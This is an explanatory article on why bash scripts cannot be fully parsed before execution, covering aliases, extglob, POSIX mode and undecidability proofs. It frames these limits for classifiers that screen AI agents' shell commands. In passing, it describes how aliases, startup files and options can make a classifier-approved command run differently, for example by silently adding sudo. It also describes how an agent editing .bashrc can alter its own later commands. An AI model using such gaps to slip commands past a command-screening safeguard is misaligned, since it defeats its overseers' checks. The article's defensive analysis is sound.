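# Why bash cannot be fully parsed before it is run

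## How bash reads, expands and runs a command

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands as text and runs them. It is part of the GNU operating system and comes with most Linux distributions. People type commands into it one at a time or store longer sequences in script files. Bash is also a programming language, with variables, loops and functions. Brian Fox of the Free Software Foundation wrote the first version as a successor to the Bourne shell, the Unix shell of the late 1970s. The core of the language follows POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems, and bash adds many extensions.

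AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, also use bash. An agent proposes a string of shell text such as `rm -r build`, and another program passes the string to bash. Many systems add a classifier that decides, before a command runs, whether to allow it, refuse it or send it for further review. *CARE* (2026), a system that screens agents' commands for bash and sh on Linux, defines the task as answering ALLOW, WARN or DENY to a single command before the shell has any side effect.

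To answer well, the classifier has to work out what the text will do without running it. This is called static analysis, and how much it can determine about a bash command depends on the order of the steps bash takes to run that command.

### From text to a running program

The bash manual's section *3.1.1 Shell Operation* (GNU) summarizes that order in seven steps, from reading the input to collecting the result. In his chapter *The Bourne-Again Shell*, Ramey, bash's maintainer, compares the process to a pipeline in which each stage transforms the data and passes it on.

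Bash first reads input from a terminal, a script file or a string supplied with the `-c` option. It reads and executes a script in parts. According to the Free Software Foundation's manual page, *BASH(1)*, bash reads at least one complete line, and all the lines of any compound command, before it executes anything in them. A compound command, such as an `if`, a loop or a group in braces, encloses other commands. A simple command is a command name with its arguments, and possibly assignments and redirections (which connect a command's input or output to a file), with no control flow.

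Bash reads so little at a time because POSIX, as Ramey explains, requires the shell to consume only the input it needs to parse a command and to leave the rest for the programs it runs. If a script reaches bash through a pipe and its second line runs a program that reads a line of input, that program reads the script's third line as data, even if the line looks like a command, and bash never sees it.

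Next, bash splits the text into words and operators, such as `;`, `|`, `&&` and `>`. Quotes hold a word together, so `'old notes.txt'` is one word despite the space. During the same step, before parsing the command, bash replaces each alias with the text stored under that name. If `ll` is an alias for `ls -l`, the parser receives `ls -l`. The stored text may contain operators and keywords, so an alias can change the structure of the command around it.

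The parser then builds a parse tree, which records which words form each command and how the commands are joined. For `cd build && make | tee log`, the tree has `cd build` on one side of the `&&` and the whole pipeline `make | tee log` on the other, because `|` binds more tightly.

At this point the words are still as the author wrote them. Bash now performs expansion: it replaces parts of words, such as variables and wildcards, with text that it computes when the command runs. The manual's page on the subject, GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, gives the order:

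1. brace expansion, which turns `a{1,2}` into `a1 a2`;
2. tilde expansion (`~` becomes a home directory), variables, arithmetic and command substitution, from left to right;
3. word splitting, which cuts the unquoted results into separate words, normally at spaces, tabs and newlines;
4. filename expansion, which replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files;
5. quote removal.

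Some of these steps change the number of words. The parser always splits `rm $f` into two words, `rm` and `$f`. If the variable `f` holds `old notes.txt`, then `rm $f` gives `rm` two arguments, `old` and `notes.txt`, while `rm "$f"` gives it one. If `f` is empty, `rm $f` gives it none.

Expansion does not change where one command ends and the next begins. A variable may hold a semicolon or a pipe sign, but bash has finished parsing by the time it inserts the value, so it treats the character as ordinary text and starts no new command, unless a command such as `eval` sends the text back to the parser. This helps a classifier, because the parse tree can be correct even when the values of the variables are unknown.

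Command substitution runs a command and inserts its output into another command's words. In `echo $(date)`, for example, bash runs `date` to determine the arguments of `echo`. Expansion can therefore start programs, so a classifier that has to answer before any side effect occurs cannot simply have bash expand the words first.

According to the Free Software Foundation manual page, when bash runs a simple command, it first sets aside any assignments in front of the command name, then expands the remaining words, performs redirections, and finally makes the assignments. `X=1 echo $X` therefore prints the old value of `X`.

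These steps produce the argument list, which is the command name and arguments after all expansions, as the program receives them. Bash looks up the name among functions, then builtins, then program files on disk, and runs the first match. A builtin is a command that bash carries out itself instead of starting a program. `cd` has to be a builtin because a separate program could change only its own directory, not the shell's.

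Bash then reads the next command, with the last command's changes to the shell state still in effect. Shell state is everything a running shell keeps that affects later commands. The manual page's list includes open files, the current directory, variables, functions, options, aliases and traps, which are commands that bash runs when it receives a given signal. Even a newly started shell has some state. It creates variables from its environment and can inherit functions the same way, and a non-interactive bash first runs the file that the variable `BASH_ENV` names, if there is one. *CARE* judges each command without tracking the ones before it. That design is simple and fast, but a command's outcome depends on more than the string that *CARE* examines.

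### Three lines, step by step

Take a shell whose current directory is `/work`. There is a subdirectory `build` that holds `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`, and `/work` itself holds a file `notes.tmp`. Nobody has defined an alias or function that interferes. The script is:

```
dir=build
cd "$dir"
rm *.tmp
```

Bash takes each line through the full cycle before it parses the next one.

| Line | Structure | Argument list | Shell state afterwards |
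|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | directory `/work`; `dir` unset |
| `dir=build` | an assignment with no command name | none | directory `/work`; `dir` is `build` |
| `cd "$dir"` | a simple command of two words | `cd`, `build` | directory `/work/build`; `dir` is `build` |
| `rm *.tmp` | a simple command of two words | `rm`, `a.tmp`, `b.tmp` | the same, apart from bookkeeping such as the exit status |

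The first line changes the shell's state because an assignment with no command after it applies to the shell itself. The second does too, because `cd` is a builtin. The third removes two files but leaves the shell's current directory and the variable as they were, because `rm` is a separate program and cannot change the state of the shell that started it.

Now suppose that `build` does not exist. The first line works as before. `cd` fails and prints an error, but bash, with its default settings, continues to the third line, still in `/work`. There `*.tmp` matches `notes.tmp`, and `rm` deletes it. The script and the parse tree of every line are the same as before, but `rm` receives a different argument list and deletes a different file.

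Unlike bash, Python parses the whole file before it runs the first line, so one unclosed bracket at the bottom prevents any of the file from running. Oil (2019), a project to build a new Unix shell, modelled its parser on those of Python and JavaScript. It aimed for what it called "static parsing", in which the parser recognises every part of a program from the source files, without any data from the running program.

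If the third line of the script above were a stray `fi`, the keyword that closes an `if`, bash would set the variable, change directory, and only then report a syntax error. The Austin Group, which maintains POSIX, explains in a proposed note that the shell executes each complete command before it splits up and parses the next, so it finds a syntax error only just before the faulty code would run. If the same three commands were on one line, separated by semicolons, bash would read the whole line, find the stray `fi` and run none of it.

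Because of this cycle, bash has already run lines one and two by the time it parses line three. In this script, those lines could affect only the expansion of line three. Other commands can change how bash parses what follows, so no program can parse every bash script in advance.

### Structure, arguments and effects

"What will this command do?" runs together three questions:

- What structure does the text have?
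- Which argument lists will result?
- What effects will those programs have?

The text of `rm *.tmp` determines the command's structure, given a few assumptions about aliases and options. The argument list also depends on the current directory and the files in it. The effects depend on the `rm` program, on file permissions and on what those files were for.

A bug in a Debian package shows how far apart the answers can be. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, describe a clean-up script for the mail server sendmail that contained this line:

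```
find /etc/mail -maxdepth 1 -size 0 | xargs -r rm
```

The line is a pipeline of two simple commands. It has no variables, wildcards or substitutions, so `find` and `xargs` receive exactly the words on the page. `find` prints the names of items of size zero, and `xargs`, rather than bash, builds the argument list for `rm` from those names. A directory can have size zero on the btrfs file system, but the maintainer had probably assumed that it never does. One user had `/etc` on btrfs, so `rm` received the name of a directory and refused to remove it, and the user could not uninstall the package. Care with bash syntax would not have caught this, because the problem came from how the file system behaves.

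We focus here on structure and argument lists, not on what individual programs do. A classifier needs separate rules for judging a program's effects, such as that `git status` is harmless or that `rm` needs a second look. These rules apply to argument lists, so they don't help if the classifier has the wrong list or misses a command because it misread where one ended and the next began.

### Why ordinary shell text is awkward to parse

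Shell text is hard to parse with the usual tools, even without aliases or anything else that changes the parser's behavior during parsing. In the textbook design, a lexer cuts characters into words and operators, usually with regular expressions, and passes them to a parser, which builds the tree, with information flowing only from lexer to parser. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) explains why this design fails for the POSIX shell language, and nearly all of its explanation also applies to bash.

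One obstacle is that the role of a word depends on its position. Their example is a pair of lines:

```
for i in a b; do echo $i; done
ls for i in a b
```

On the first line `for` and `in` are keywords of a loop. On the second they are arguments to `ls`, presumably the names of files. Assignments behave in the same way. `CC=gcc make` runs `make` with the variable `CC` set in its environment, while `make CC=cc` runs `make` with `CC=cc` as an ordinary argument. A classifier that took the first word of every line for the command name would conclude that the first of these runs a program named `CC=gcc`. Ramey offers a line that bash accepts without complaint and that prints the word "for":

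```
for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for
```

The lexer cannot label any of those words without information about how far the parser has got. The meaning of a newline also depends on context. It can end a command or the list of a `for` loop, but if it comes straight after an unquoted backslash, bash removes it and joins the two lines.

Nested quotation also makes it harder to split a command into words. In `echo x$BAR" "$(echo $(date))`, everything after `echo` and the space is a single word, with one command substitution inside another. To find the end of the word, a lexer has to match each closing parenthesis to its opening one, at any depth. A regular expression in the strict sense corresponds to a machine with a fixed amount of memory, so it can track nesting only up to a set depth. The lexer needs a stack because a stack can grow with the nesting.

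Here-documents, which are blocks of text placed in a script as input for a command, make trouble in another way. Jeannerod and colleagues give a case with two on one line:

```
cat > toJohn << EOF1 ; cat > toJane << EOF2
Hi John!
EOF1
Hi Jane!
EOF2
```

The first `cat` gets "Hi John!" and the second gets "Hi Jane!". The script's author chooses the end markers, so the lexer has to store them, finish reading the first line, and then collect the two texts in order. If one of the greetings were `rm -r build`, it would still be text for a file and nothing would be deleted, so a classifier that searches for dangerous-looking strings would raise a false alarm. A classifier that skips here-document text could make the opposite mistake and miss a command that runs, because when the end marker has no quotes, as here, bash expands variables and runs command substitutions inside the text.

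These problems are hard for whoever writes the parser, but they are solvable. Jeannerod and colleagues let information flow in both directions between the lexer and the parser. When the lexer meets a word that might be a keyword, it first passes the word to the parser as a keyword. The word remains a keyword unless this causes a syntax error, in which case the lexer goes back to the saved state and treats it as an ordinary word. Recursive rules in the lexer handle the nesting.

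The parser accepted 31,484 of the 31,521 POSIX shell scripts tested from the installation and removal scripts in Debian's software packages, or 99.88%, and took 12 milliseconds on average. The test excluded the 296 bash scripts. The paper acknowledges that accepting a script does not prove the parser produced the right tree. This matters for a classifier because a wrong tree may be worse than no tree.

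The scripts also contained almost none of the constructs that the paper lists as capable of making analysis impossible. `eval` appeared 42 times, in 30 files, and `alias` appeared twice.

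## Aliases and shell options that change how later lines are parsed

Aliases are rare in scripts like those in Debian's packages, but common in shell startup files. They are the simplest case of one command changing how a later one is parsed. A few shell options can do the same.

### What an alias replaces

The line `alias ll='ls -l'` is an ordinary command that runs the builtin `alias`, which adds an entry to a table in the shell state. From then on, when bash reads an unquoted word that could be the first word of a simple command, it looks for the word in that table. If the word is there, as GNU's *Aliases* explains, bash replaces it with the stored text and reads on as if that text had been in the input. Ramey (2023) calls this a completely lexical operation. It happens in the lexer, before the grammar applies, so the stored text can contain any piece of shell syntax.

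Variables and functions can store the same text, but they behave differently:

```
alias pair='echo one; echo two'
text='echo one; echo two'
both() { echo one; echo two; }
```

On a later line, bash expands `pair three` to `echo one; echo two three`, which is two commands, with `three` as an argument of the second. `$text three` is a single simple command that prints `one; echo two three`, because bash inserts a variable's value only after parsing. `both three` is also a single simple command, because bash looks up the function only when it runs the command. It then passes `three` as an argument, which this function ignores. A classifier with no information about the shell state would still get the structure of the last two right, but it would count one command in `pair three`, where bash runs two.

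An alias can also supply a keyword:

```
alias unless='if !'
unless test -f notes.txt; then echo missing; fi
```

Without the alias, the word `then` is a syntax error. With it, the second line is a normal `if`. Even half a pair of quotes will do, as in an example from Sabar (2024), in *Bash-Compliant PaSh*, a Brown University thesis on parsing bash:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
alias my_command="echo '"
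my_command hi'
```

Bash reads the last line as `echo ' hi'`. A parser that doesn't know about the alias finds an unclosed quote. If the script had another single quote further down, that parser would treat everything between the two quotes as text, including any commands, and might find no error.

A parser that imitates bash must also follow some smaller alias rules. Bash checks the first word of an alias's stored text for aliases too, but it does not expand a name inside its own expansion, so `alias ls='ls -F'` does not loop forever. If the stored text ends in a blank, bash also checks the word after the alias. Oregon State University's *Alias Substitution* gives the example `alias x='echo hello!'`, with which `x x` prints `hello! x`. With a space before the closing quote of the definition, the same command prints `hello! echo hello!`. People write `alias sudo='sudo '` for this reason,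 so that their other aliases still work after `sudo`. Quoting any part of the name, as in `\ls`, prevents the replacement.

### When a definition takes effect

Bash expands aliases as it reads a line or compound command, before it runs any part of it. The resulting rules, which GNU calls "somewhat confusing", all follow from what bash has already read when `alias` runs. The examples below assume a bash script with aliases switched on, and no program or function called `greet`.

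```
alias greet='echo hello'; greet
```

This fails with "command not found". Bash had read the whole line, including the second `greet`, before it ran `alias`. With a newline instead of the semicolon, it works:

```
alias greet='echo hello'
greet
```

Redefining an alias and using it on the same line is easier to miss, because it causes no error. If `greet` already stands for `echo hello`, then `alias greet='echo goodbye'; greet` prints "hello". `greet` prints "goodbye" only from the next line on.

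Inside an `if`, even separate lines don't help:

```
if true; then
  alias greet='echo hello'
  greet
fi
greet
```

The first `greet` fails, because bash read everything down to `fi` before it ran the definition. The second prints "hello".

A function adds another delay:

```
setup() {
  alias greet='echo hello'
  greet
}
setup
greet
```

Bash expands aliases when it reads a function's definition, before it runs any commands in the body. If a script with alias expansion enabled defines a function `setup` that creates the alias `greet` and then uses it, the `greet` in the body fails every time the script calls `setup`, because bash keeps the body as it first parsed it. A `greet` on a line after the call works, since `setup` has run by then. If `greet` is already an alias when bash reads a function that uses it, the function keeps the replacement text even after the alias is removed.

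`eval`, which runs its arguments as shell code, gets around the delay:

```
alias greet='echo hello'; eval greet
```

This prints "hello", although everything is on one line. When bash first reads the line, `greet` is only an argument of `eval`, so bash does not expand it. By the time `eval` passes the word back to the parser, the alias exists. Bash applies the same rules to lines within the string given to `eval`, so an alias works if its definition and use are on separate lines of the string, but not if they are on one line with a semicolon between them.

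By default, bash generally waits until it runs a command substitution before expanding the aliases in it, according to the manual's page *Bash and POSIX*. If a script defines a function containing both `greet` and `echo "$(greet)"`, then defines `greet` as an alias and calls the function, the plain `greet` fails but the one in the substitution works. In POSIX mode, which makes bash follow the POSIX standard more closely, both fail because bash expands the aliases in a substitution when it first parses the substitution.

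Users have been reporting this timing as a bug for more than thirty years. In *POSIX alias expansion bugs (in bash 1.05)*, Litmaath (1990) argued that a semicolon and a newline should be equivalent between an alias and its use, as they are in a `for` loop. Litmaath quotes Ramey's answer that this is "how aliases are defined to behave". Ramey added that Litmaath could call it a design error, but that ksh, another Unix shell, did the same. Litmaath wanted bash to divide the line into commands and run them in turn, expanding each alias when its command ran.

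If bash parsed a line before expanding its aliases, an alias could no longer supply an `if` or an opening quote, because the line's structure would already be fixed. If bash instead parsed and ran one command at a time within a line, it could run the first half before finding a syntax error in the second, which it now avoids.

When a user reported in 2012 that a function could not use an alias defined in the same conditional, Ramey (2012) pointed to the manual's advice to put alias definitions on a separate line and keep them out of compound commands. Ramey (2024) gave the same answer to a report about bash 5.2, quoting the manual's timing rules in full. Anyone writing a classifier can therefore treat the timing as a specification, at least for bash, and should not expect a future version to remove the problem.

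### Which shells expand aliases

Interactive bash shells expand aliases by default, but scripts and `bash -c` commands do not unless the `expand_aliases` option is turned on, usually with `shopt -s expand_aliases`. In POSIX mode, bash always expands aliases, including in scripts. A script can enter that mode with `set -o posix`, and bash enters it automatically, after reading its start-up files, when started as `sh`.

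This last case is easy to overlook because `sh` is a different program on different systems. On Fedora 37 the manual page for `sh` is GNU's *bash* (2022), while Debian uses a smaller shell called dash. A classifier built on the assumption that aliases are off in non-interactive shells is right about `bash -c` but wrong about `sh -c` on Fedora.

Zsh, the default shell on macOS, expands aliases in non-interactive shells without any special option. However, the Zsh manual warns that zsh parses the whole argument of `zsh -c` as one unit, so an alias defined in that argument does not work even on later lines. Magnusson (2014), on the zsh developers' mailing list, quotes tests by Stephane Chazelas that show this failure and show that zsh treats a string given to `eval` the same way. The table gives the result of one experiment with a two-line string that defines an alias on its first line and uses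 it on its second.

| Command | Are aliases on? | Does the second line use the alias? |
|---|---|---|
| `bash -c` | no | no |
| `bash -O expand_aliases -c` | yes | yes |
| `sh -c`, where `sh` is bash | yes | yes |
| `zsh -c` | yes | no |

Tjoelker (2015), answering a question about dash, notes that POSIX does not specify whether a shell must parse a whole `-c` or `eval` string before running any of it. When a script reads in a file with the `.` command, some shells, including ksh93, parse the whole file before running it, while most others parse it as they go.

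Zsh also has global aliases, which it expands anywhere on a line, not only where a command name could stand. After `alias -g SAVE='> log.txt'`, the command `echo done SAVE` writes to `log.txt`, though it looks like `echo` with two arguments. A classifier for bash has to check for aliases in command position and in the word after an alias that ends in a blank, while one for zsh has to check almost every unquoted word.

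According to The Open Group's *alias* (2024), the POSIX standard's page on the command, an alias definition affects the current shell and its subshells. It does not affect the shell's parent or, unlike an environment variable, the programs the shell starts. An agent that gets a fresh shell for every command therefore cannot carry an alias from one command to the next unless it writes the definition to a file that the next shell reads. In a single long-lived shell, an alias stays in force until something removes it.

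### Extglob and other switches in the parser

`extglob`, the bash option that most often surprises people, is off by default. It adds five kinds of filename pattern, such as `@(a|b)`, which matches `a` or `b`, and `!(*.txt)`, which matches every name that does not end in `.txt`. Normally, parentheses and `|` are operators that end a word. With `extglob` on, bash reads `!(*.txt)` as part of a word, so the option changes where words begin and end.

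A parser with the wrong setting usually reports a syntax error, so somebody notices, but some text is valid under either setting. With `extglob` off, `!(true)` runs the command `true` in a subshell and reverses its exit status. With `extglob` on, the same text is a pattern that matches every file not called `true`, and bash tries to run the first matching filename as a command.

The timing is the same as for aliases. Ramey (2018) responded to a report that this command fails:

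```
bash -c 'shopt -s extglob; echo @(foo*|bar*)'
```

Bash parses the parenthesis before it runs `shopt`, because both are on one line. The Unix & Linux Stack Exchange question *setting bash options in a compound command* describes three scripts that turn the option on just before using a pattern, one each inside an `if`, a group in braces and a subshell. All three fail, but they work if `shopt` comes before the compound command.

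Bash needs `extglob` both during parsing, to switch off the usual meaning of the parentheses, and during execution, to select the right kind of pattern matching (Ramey 2009). If a script turns the option off between defining a function and calling it, a `case` inside the function can therefore parse correctly but match the wrong strings.

Most of bash's pattern options do not affect parsing. `nullglob`, for example, removes a pattern that matches no files instead of leaving it unchanged. This can change a command's argument list but not the parse tree. Millar (2023) explained on a bash mailing list that a user could turn on `nullglob` late in a script, but not `extglob`, because `nullglob` introduces no new syntax.

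Sabar's thesis shows what all this means for a program that has to parse a script in advance. Sabar built libbash, a Python library that calls bash's own parser and returns the parse tree without running the script. The library was for PaSh, a tool that speeds up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. Because it uses the real parser, libbash should agree with bash about almost everything. Yet it rejects this valid script:

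```
shopt -s extglob
ls !(*.txt)
```

Libbash does not run the first line, so the option is still off when it parses the second. One could try to fix this by having the library carry out `shopt` and `alias` commands and nothing else. Sabar objects that a script may define an alias only if some other command succeeds, as this one does:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
if make test; then
  alias greet="echo '"
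fi
greet hello'
```

Whether the last line is valid depends on whether `make test` succeeds, and in general the only way to find out is to run it. A proof that no program can parse every shell script in advance uses the same idea. Sabar therefore lists commands that change parsing as an inherent limitation, separately from the bugs, and chose to ignore them all for consistency. The thesis suggests that a later version could carry out such commands at the top level of a script, where people usually put them. That would handle the `extglob` script but not the one with the `if`.

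Other switches affect fewer commands:

- **POSIX mode** changes more than aliases. In default bash, `time -p make | tee log` measures the whole pipeline, because `time` is a keyword. In POSIX mode `time` is not a keyword when the next word begins with a hyphen, so the line runs a program called `time` that measures only `make`. POSIX mode also changes the effect of single quotes inside a `${...}` within double quotes, so the two modes can disagree about where such an expansion ends.
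- **Reserved words**, such as `if`, can be aliases in default bash. In POSIX mode bash does not expand them where it would recognise them as keywords.
- **`interactive_comments`**, which is on by default, makes `#` start a comment in an interactive shell. If someone turns it off, bash treats the rest of the line as shell text, including any semicolons.
- **`extquote`**, also on by default, controls whether bash recognises the quoting form `$'...'` inside certain double-quoted expansions. GNU's *The Shopt Builtin* lists it with the other options, among them several that restore the behaviour of older versions of bash.

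Zsh also has options that change parsing. With `RC_QUOTES` on, two single quotes in a row inside a single-quoted string stand for one literal quote. With it off, they end one string and begin another. The Zsh manual gives the example `print ''''`, which prints one single quote with the option on and an empty line with it off.

### How common aliases are, and what they change

Debian's package scripts have to run on any Debian machine, whereas people mostly write aliases for themselves. In *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*, Schröder and Cito (2020) collected an estimated 94% of the public shell files on GitHub that were under 29 KB and contained the word "alias". After removing exact duplicates, they extracted 2,204,199 alias definitions. About 86% of the definitions came from common start-up scripts such as `.bashrc`. Files with at least one alias had a median of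 six.

Many of these definitions reuse the name of an existing command:

| What the alias does | Definitions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same command with different defaults (`ls` becomes `ls -G`) | 319,239 | 14.48% |
| Runs a different command (`more` becomes `less`) | 100,564 | 4.56% |

The two groups do not overlap, so together they make up about 19% of all definitions. The most common alias name overall was `ls`, with 83,782 definitions. Some of these were probably copied, since Ubuntu's default `.bashrc` for new users contains an alias for `ls`.

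Most of these changes are mild. More than half of the aliases in the first group turn on coloured output, and most of those for `rm`, `cp` and `mv` add `-i`, which makes the command ask before it deletes or overwrites a file. Other aliases change more. Schröder and Cito found 93,683 definitions (4.25%) that put `sudo` in front of a command, which runs it with administrator rights, but they do not report how many keep the command's original name. They also found 204,142 (9.26%) that join several commands with pipes, semicolons or similar operators, so one word stands for a longer structure.

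People who publish their configuration may customise more than others, and the figures count alias definitions, not users or uses. They still show that it is quite normal for developers to alias a familiar command name to something else.

This matters for a classifier when the agent's shell loads the user's start-up files. Suppose the system starts an interactive bash to give the agent the same tools and settings as the user. Bash then reads `.bashrc` and expands any aliases defined there. If `mv` is an alias for `mv -i`, the classifier approves `mv draft.txt final.txt` but the shell runs `mv -i draft.txt final.txt`, which may wait for an answer the agent doesn't know it has to give. More seriously, an alias can add `sudo` to a command that the classifier approved on the assumption that it would run without administrator rights. In both cases the classifier has the wrong argument list even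 though it parsed the text correctly.

In zsh, whether scripts see an alias also depends on which startup file defines it. Zsh's *How to get various things to work* recommends `.zshrc`, which only interactive shells read, for aliases that the user does not want in scripts. Aliases in `.zshenv` also reach scripts and `zsh -c` commands. A non-interactive bash usually does not expand aliases, unless `BASH_ENV` names a file that turns `expand_aliases` on and defines some. To start the classifier and the shell from the same state, the user has to control which files the shell reads and which options it starts with. An agent that can edit those files can change what its own later commands mean, so a classifier should treat a write to `.bashrc` as a change to code.

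## Why no program can parse every bash script in advance

A script can make an alias definition depend on whether another command succeeds, and the alias can change the structure of every line after it. Therefore, there can be no static parser for all of bash, meaning a program that takes the text of any script, always finishes, and either returns the parse tree that bash would build or reports a syntax error where bash would.

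The argument has three premises:

1. The parse tree of a line can depend on the shell state at the moment when bash reads the line.
2. The shell state can depend on the result of any computation.
3. No program can predict the result of every computation.

Aliases and `extglob` let commands that have already run change how bash parses later lines. Because bash has loops, conditionals and variables of any length, a script can carry out any calculation that a program in another language can, and an `if` can then define an alias or not, depending on the result. A theorem from the 1930s proves that no program can work out the result of every such calculation in advance.

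Running a script to find out its structure would not give a static parser, because some scripts never finish.

### An alias that decides whether `for` is a keyword

Jeannerod and colleagues published a short script that makes the problem concrete. They wrote it for the POSIX shell. This is a version for bash, which needs the extra first line:

```
shopt -s expand_aliases
if ./foo; then
  alias maybe='ls'
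else
  alias maybe=''
fi
maybe for n in 1 2; do echo $n; done
```

By the time bash reads the last line, it has run `./foo` and defined the alias one way or the other. If `./foo` failed, `maybe` stands for nothing. Bash drops it and reads on, so `for` is the first word of the command and therefore a keyword. The line has this tree:

```
for loop
├─ variable: n
├─ values: 1, 2
└─ body
   └─ simple command: echo $n
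```

The output is `1` and `2` on separate lines.

If `./foo` succeeded, bash reads `ls for n in 1 2; do echo $n; done`. Now `for` is an argument of `ls`, like `n`, `in`, `1` and `2`:

```
simple command: ls for n in 1 2
;
do   <- syntax error
```

The keyword `do` cannot begin a command, so bash cannot build a complete parse tree. It prints an error and runs no part of the line, not even the `ls`.

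Régis-Gianas and Treinen use a variant in which the alias expands to either `for` or nothing, so whether the script has a syntax error again depends on `./foo`. In both versions, one of the two readings is a syntax error, but a script can also have two valid readings. If `maybe` is an alias for either `echo` or the empty string, and the last line is `maybe rm -r build`, bash either prints `rm -r build` or deletes a directory.

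### From the halting problem to the parser

The halting problem is to write a program that takes the text of any program and determines whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. Suppose there were one, called `halts`, that was always correct. One could then write a program that runs `halts` on its own text, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. The proof assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle detect an endless loop by waiting for the machine to return to an earlier state, but even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than anyone could ever check.

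A reduction carries this result over to parsing, by showing that a static parser for bash would solve the halting problem. Take any program P that needs no input. Write a bash function, `finishes_within`, that simulates P for a given number of steps and succeeds if P finishes in that time. Then put it into the script in place of `./foo`, with the two aliases swapped:

```
if finishes_within "$1"; then
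  alias maybe=''
else
  alias maybe='ls'
fi
maybe for n in 1 2; do echo $n; done
```

`$1` is the number the user passes to the script. The simulation stops after that many steps, so bash always reaches the last line. If P finishes after 5,000 steps, the last line is a loop whenever the number is 5,000 or more. If P never finishes, the last line is not a loop for any number. A program that could tell from the script's text whether the last line can ever be a loop could also tell whether P finishes. No program can do that for every P, so no program can tell for every script whether its last line can be a loop.

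A static parser would fail on some scripts even if it were given every input, including the number the user will pass. Suppose a static parser always finishes and is right about every line that bash reaches. We can replace `./foo` in the original script with a function that runs this parser on the script's own text and succeeds if the parser reports a loop on the last line. Bash will reach that line because the parser always finishes. If the parser reports a loop, `maybe` becomes `ls` and bash finds a syntax error. If it reports anything else, `maybe` becomes empty and bash runs a loop, so the parser is wrong in both cases. The script doesn't need an outside program, since its author can write the parser in bash and include it.

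### An array that decides whether text is arithmetic

Andy Chu, who develops the Oil shell, reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016). Bash has two kinds of array. An indexed array numbers its elements, and bash evaluates whatever stands between the square brackets as arithmetic. An associative array labels its elements with strings, so the text between the brackets is a key. The assignment looks the same for both:

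```
array[X=b+2*3]=c
```

Chu's script declares `array` as indexed (`declare -a`) if the user passes no arguments, and as associative (`declare -A`) otherwise. It then sets `b` to 1, runs the assignment and prints the result:

| Arguments to the script | Kind of array | Index | Value | `X` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | indexed | `7` | `c` | `7` |
| one | associative | `X=b+2*3` | `c` | undefined |

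For the indexed array, bash calculates 1 + 2 × 3, stores the result in `X` as a side effect, and puts `c` in element 7. Variables in arithmetic need no dollar sign, so `b` means the value of `b`. The tree is:

```
assignment
├─ target: array, at position
│    assignment
│    ├─ target: X
│    └─ add
│       ├─ variable b
│       └─ multiply: 2, 3
└─ value: c
```

For the associative array, the seven characters in the brackets are just a label:

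```
assignment
├─ target: array, at key "X=b+2*3"
└─ value: c
```

Chu's test on the number of arguments could be replaced with any other computation, so the reduction works here too. The script can declare the array as indexed if P finishes within the given number of steps, and as associative if it doesn't.

### What counts as parsing

The two accounts differ on which constructs prevent parsing in advance. Chu calls the array assignment the only construct in bash that a parser cannot handle in advance. Another of Chu's posts, *New Terminology* (2016), describes shell as statically parseable except for associative arrays, which bash 4.0 added in 2009. On that view, the POSIX shell can be parsed in advance because it has no associative arrays. But Jeannerod and Treinen, in *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* (2018), say that parsing the POSIX shell is undecidable if scripts can use `alias`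 without restriction.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "parsing". For Jeannerod and colleagues, it means producing the tree that the grammar in the POSIX standard assigns to a script. That grammar applies to words after aliases have been replaced, so a parser that ignores aliases gets the wrong tree. But the grammar doesn't describe the contents of arithmetic expressions, and in 2018 Régis-Gianas and Treinen listed arithmetic as something their parser did not yet handle.

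Chu draws the boundary of parsing differently, including the inside of a subscript but leaving out aliases. *How to Parse Shell Like a Programming Language* (2019) divides shell into four languages that can contain one another: commands, words, arithmetic and the conditions inside `[[ ]]`. The parser has to recognise all four, including inside subscripts. *Oil's Parser Doesn't Worry About Aliases and Prompts* (2020) treats alias expansion separately. OSH, Oil's version of the existing shell language, expands aliases by calling the parser again. Chu admits that this makes OSH behave slightly differently from other shells, but adds that none of the four shells in a comparison agreed on all the alias tests.

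According to Sabar, bash's parser does not distinguish between kinds of word, apart from some flags that hint at what a word contains. It passes `$var` and `${param:+word}` on as strings, and bash takes them apart only when it runs the command. `array[X=b+2*3]=c` is therefore a single word in bash's syntax tree, whether the array is indexed or associative.

Even by Chu's definition, the `extglob` option is another case besides the array. The Oil project's *Known Differences Between OSH and Other Shells* notes that `extglob` determines whether bash reads some expressions as an extended pattern or as the negation of a condition. The option also affects commands. If a script turns it on inside an `if`, a later `!(true)` has two possible parse trees, even without an alias or array.

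Arithmetic is a problem for parsing in the POSIX shell too. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) gives a precise mathematical description of the shell's behavior, in which the shell expands the text between `$((` and `))` before parsing it as arithmetic. For example, `echo $((1 + 2 $op 3))` prints 7 if `op` holds `*` and 6 if it holds `+`. The parse tree also changes, because multiplication binds more tightly than addition. So if parsing includes finding the structure of arithmetic, POSIX shell scripts can have parts without a fixed tree.

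The impossibility result therefore holds under both definitions, though for different reasons. The alias case is more serious for a classifier because an alias can change which commands a line contains, while the kind of array affects only what happens inside one assignment. That assignment can still affect the arguments of later commands. After Chu's script, `echo $X` gives `echo` one argument or none, depending on the kind of array.

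### The same problem in Perl, C++ and Make

Some other languages share this problem, though Python and Java avoid it entirely. Chu gives a line of Perl, `whatever / 25 ; # / ; die "this dies!";`, whose structure depends on the function `whatever`. If `whatever` takes no arguments, the first slash means division and `#` starts a comment. If it takes an argument, the two slashes enclose a search pattern and the program goes on to run `die`, which stops it. Perl can run code that defines functions while it is still reading the file, so the structure can depend on any computation. Make, a tool for building software, has a similar problem when a line consists only of a variable. If the variable expands to the first line of a build rule, an indented line below it is a shell command. Otherwise, the same line may assign a variable. C++ is different, as Chu's project wiki, *Language Design and Theory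 of Computation* (2017), explains. Its parser can depend on arbitrary computations by templates, which are code that the compiler evaluates during compilation, so in theory the compiler may never finish. If it does finish, the whole tree is known before the program starts, whereas bash, Perl and Make alternate between parsing and execution.

### Undetermined is not the same as undecidable

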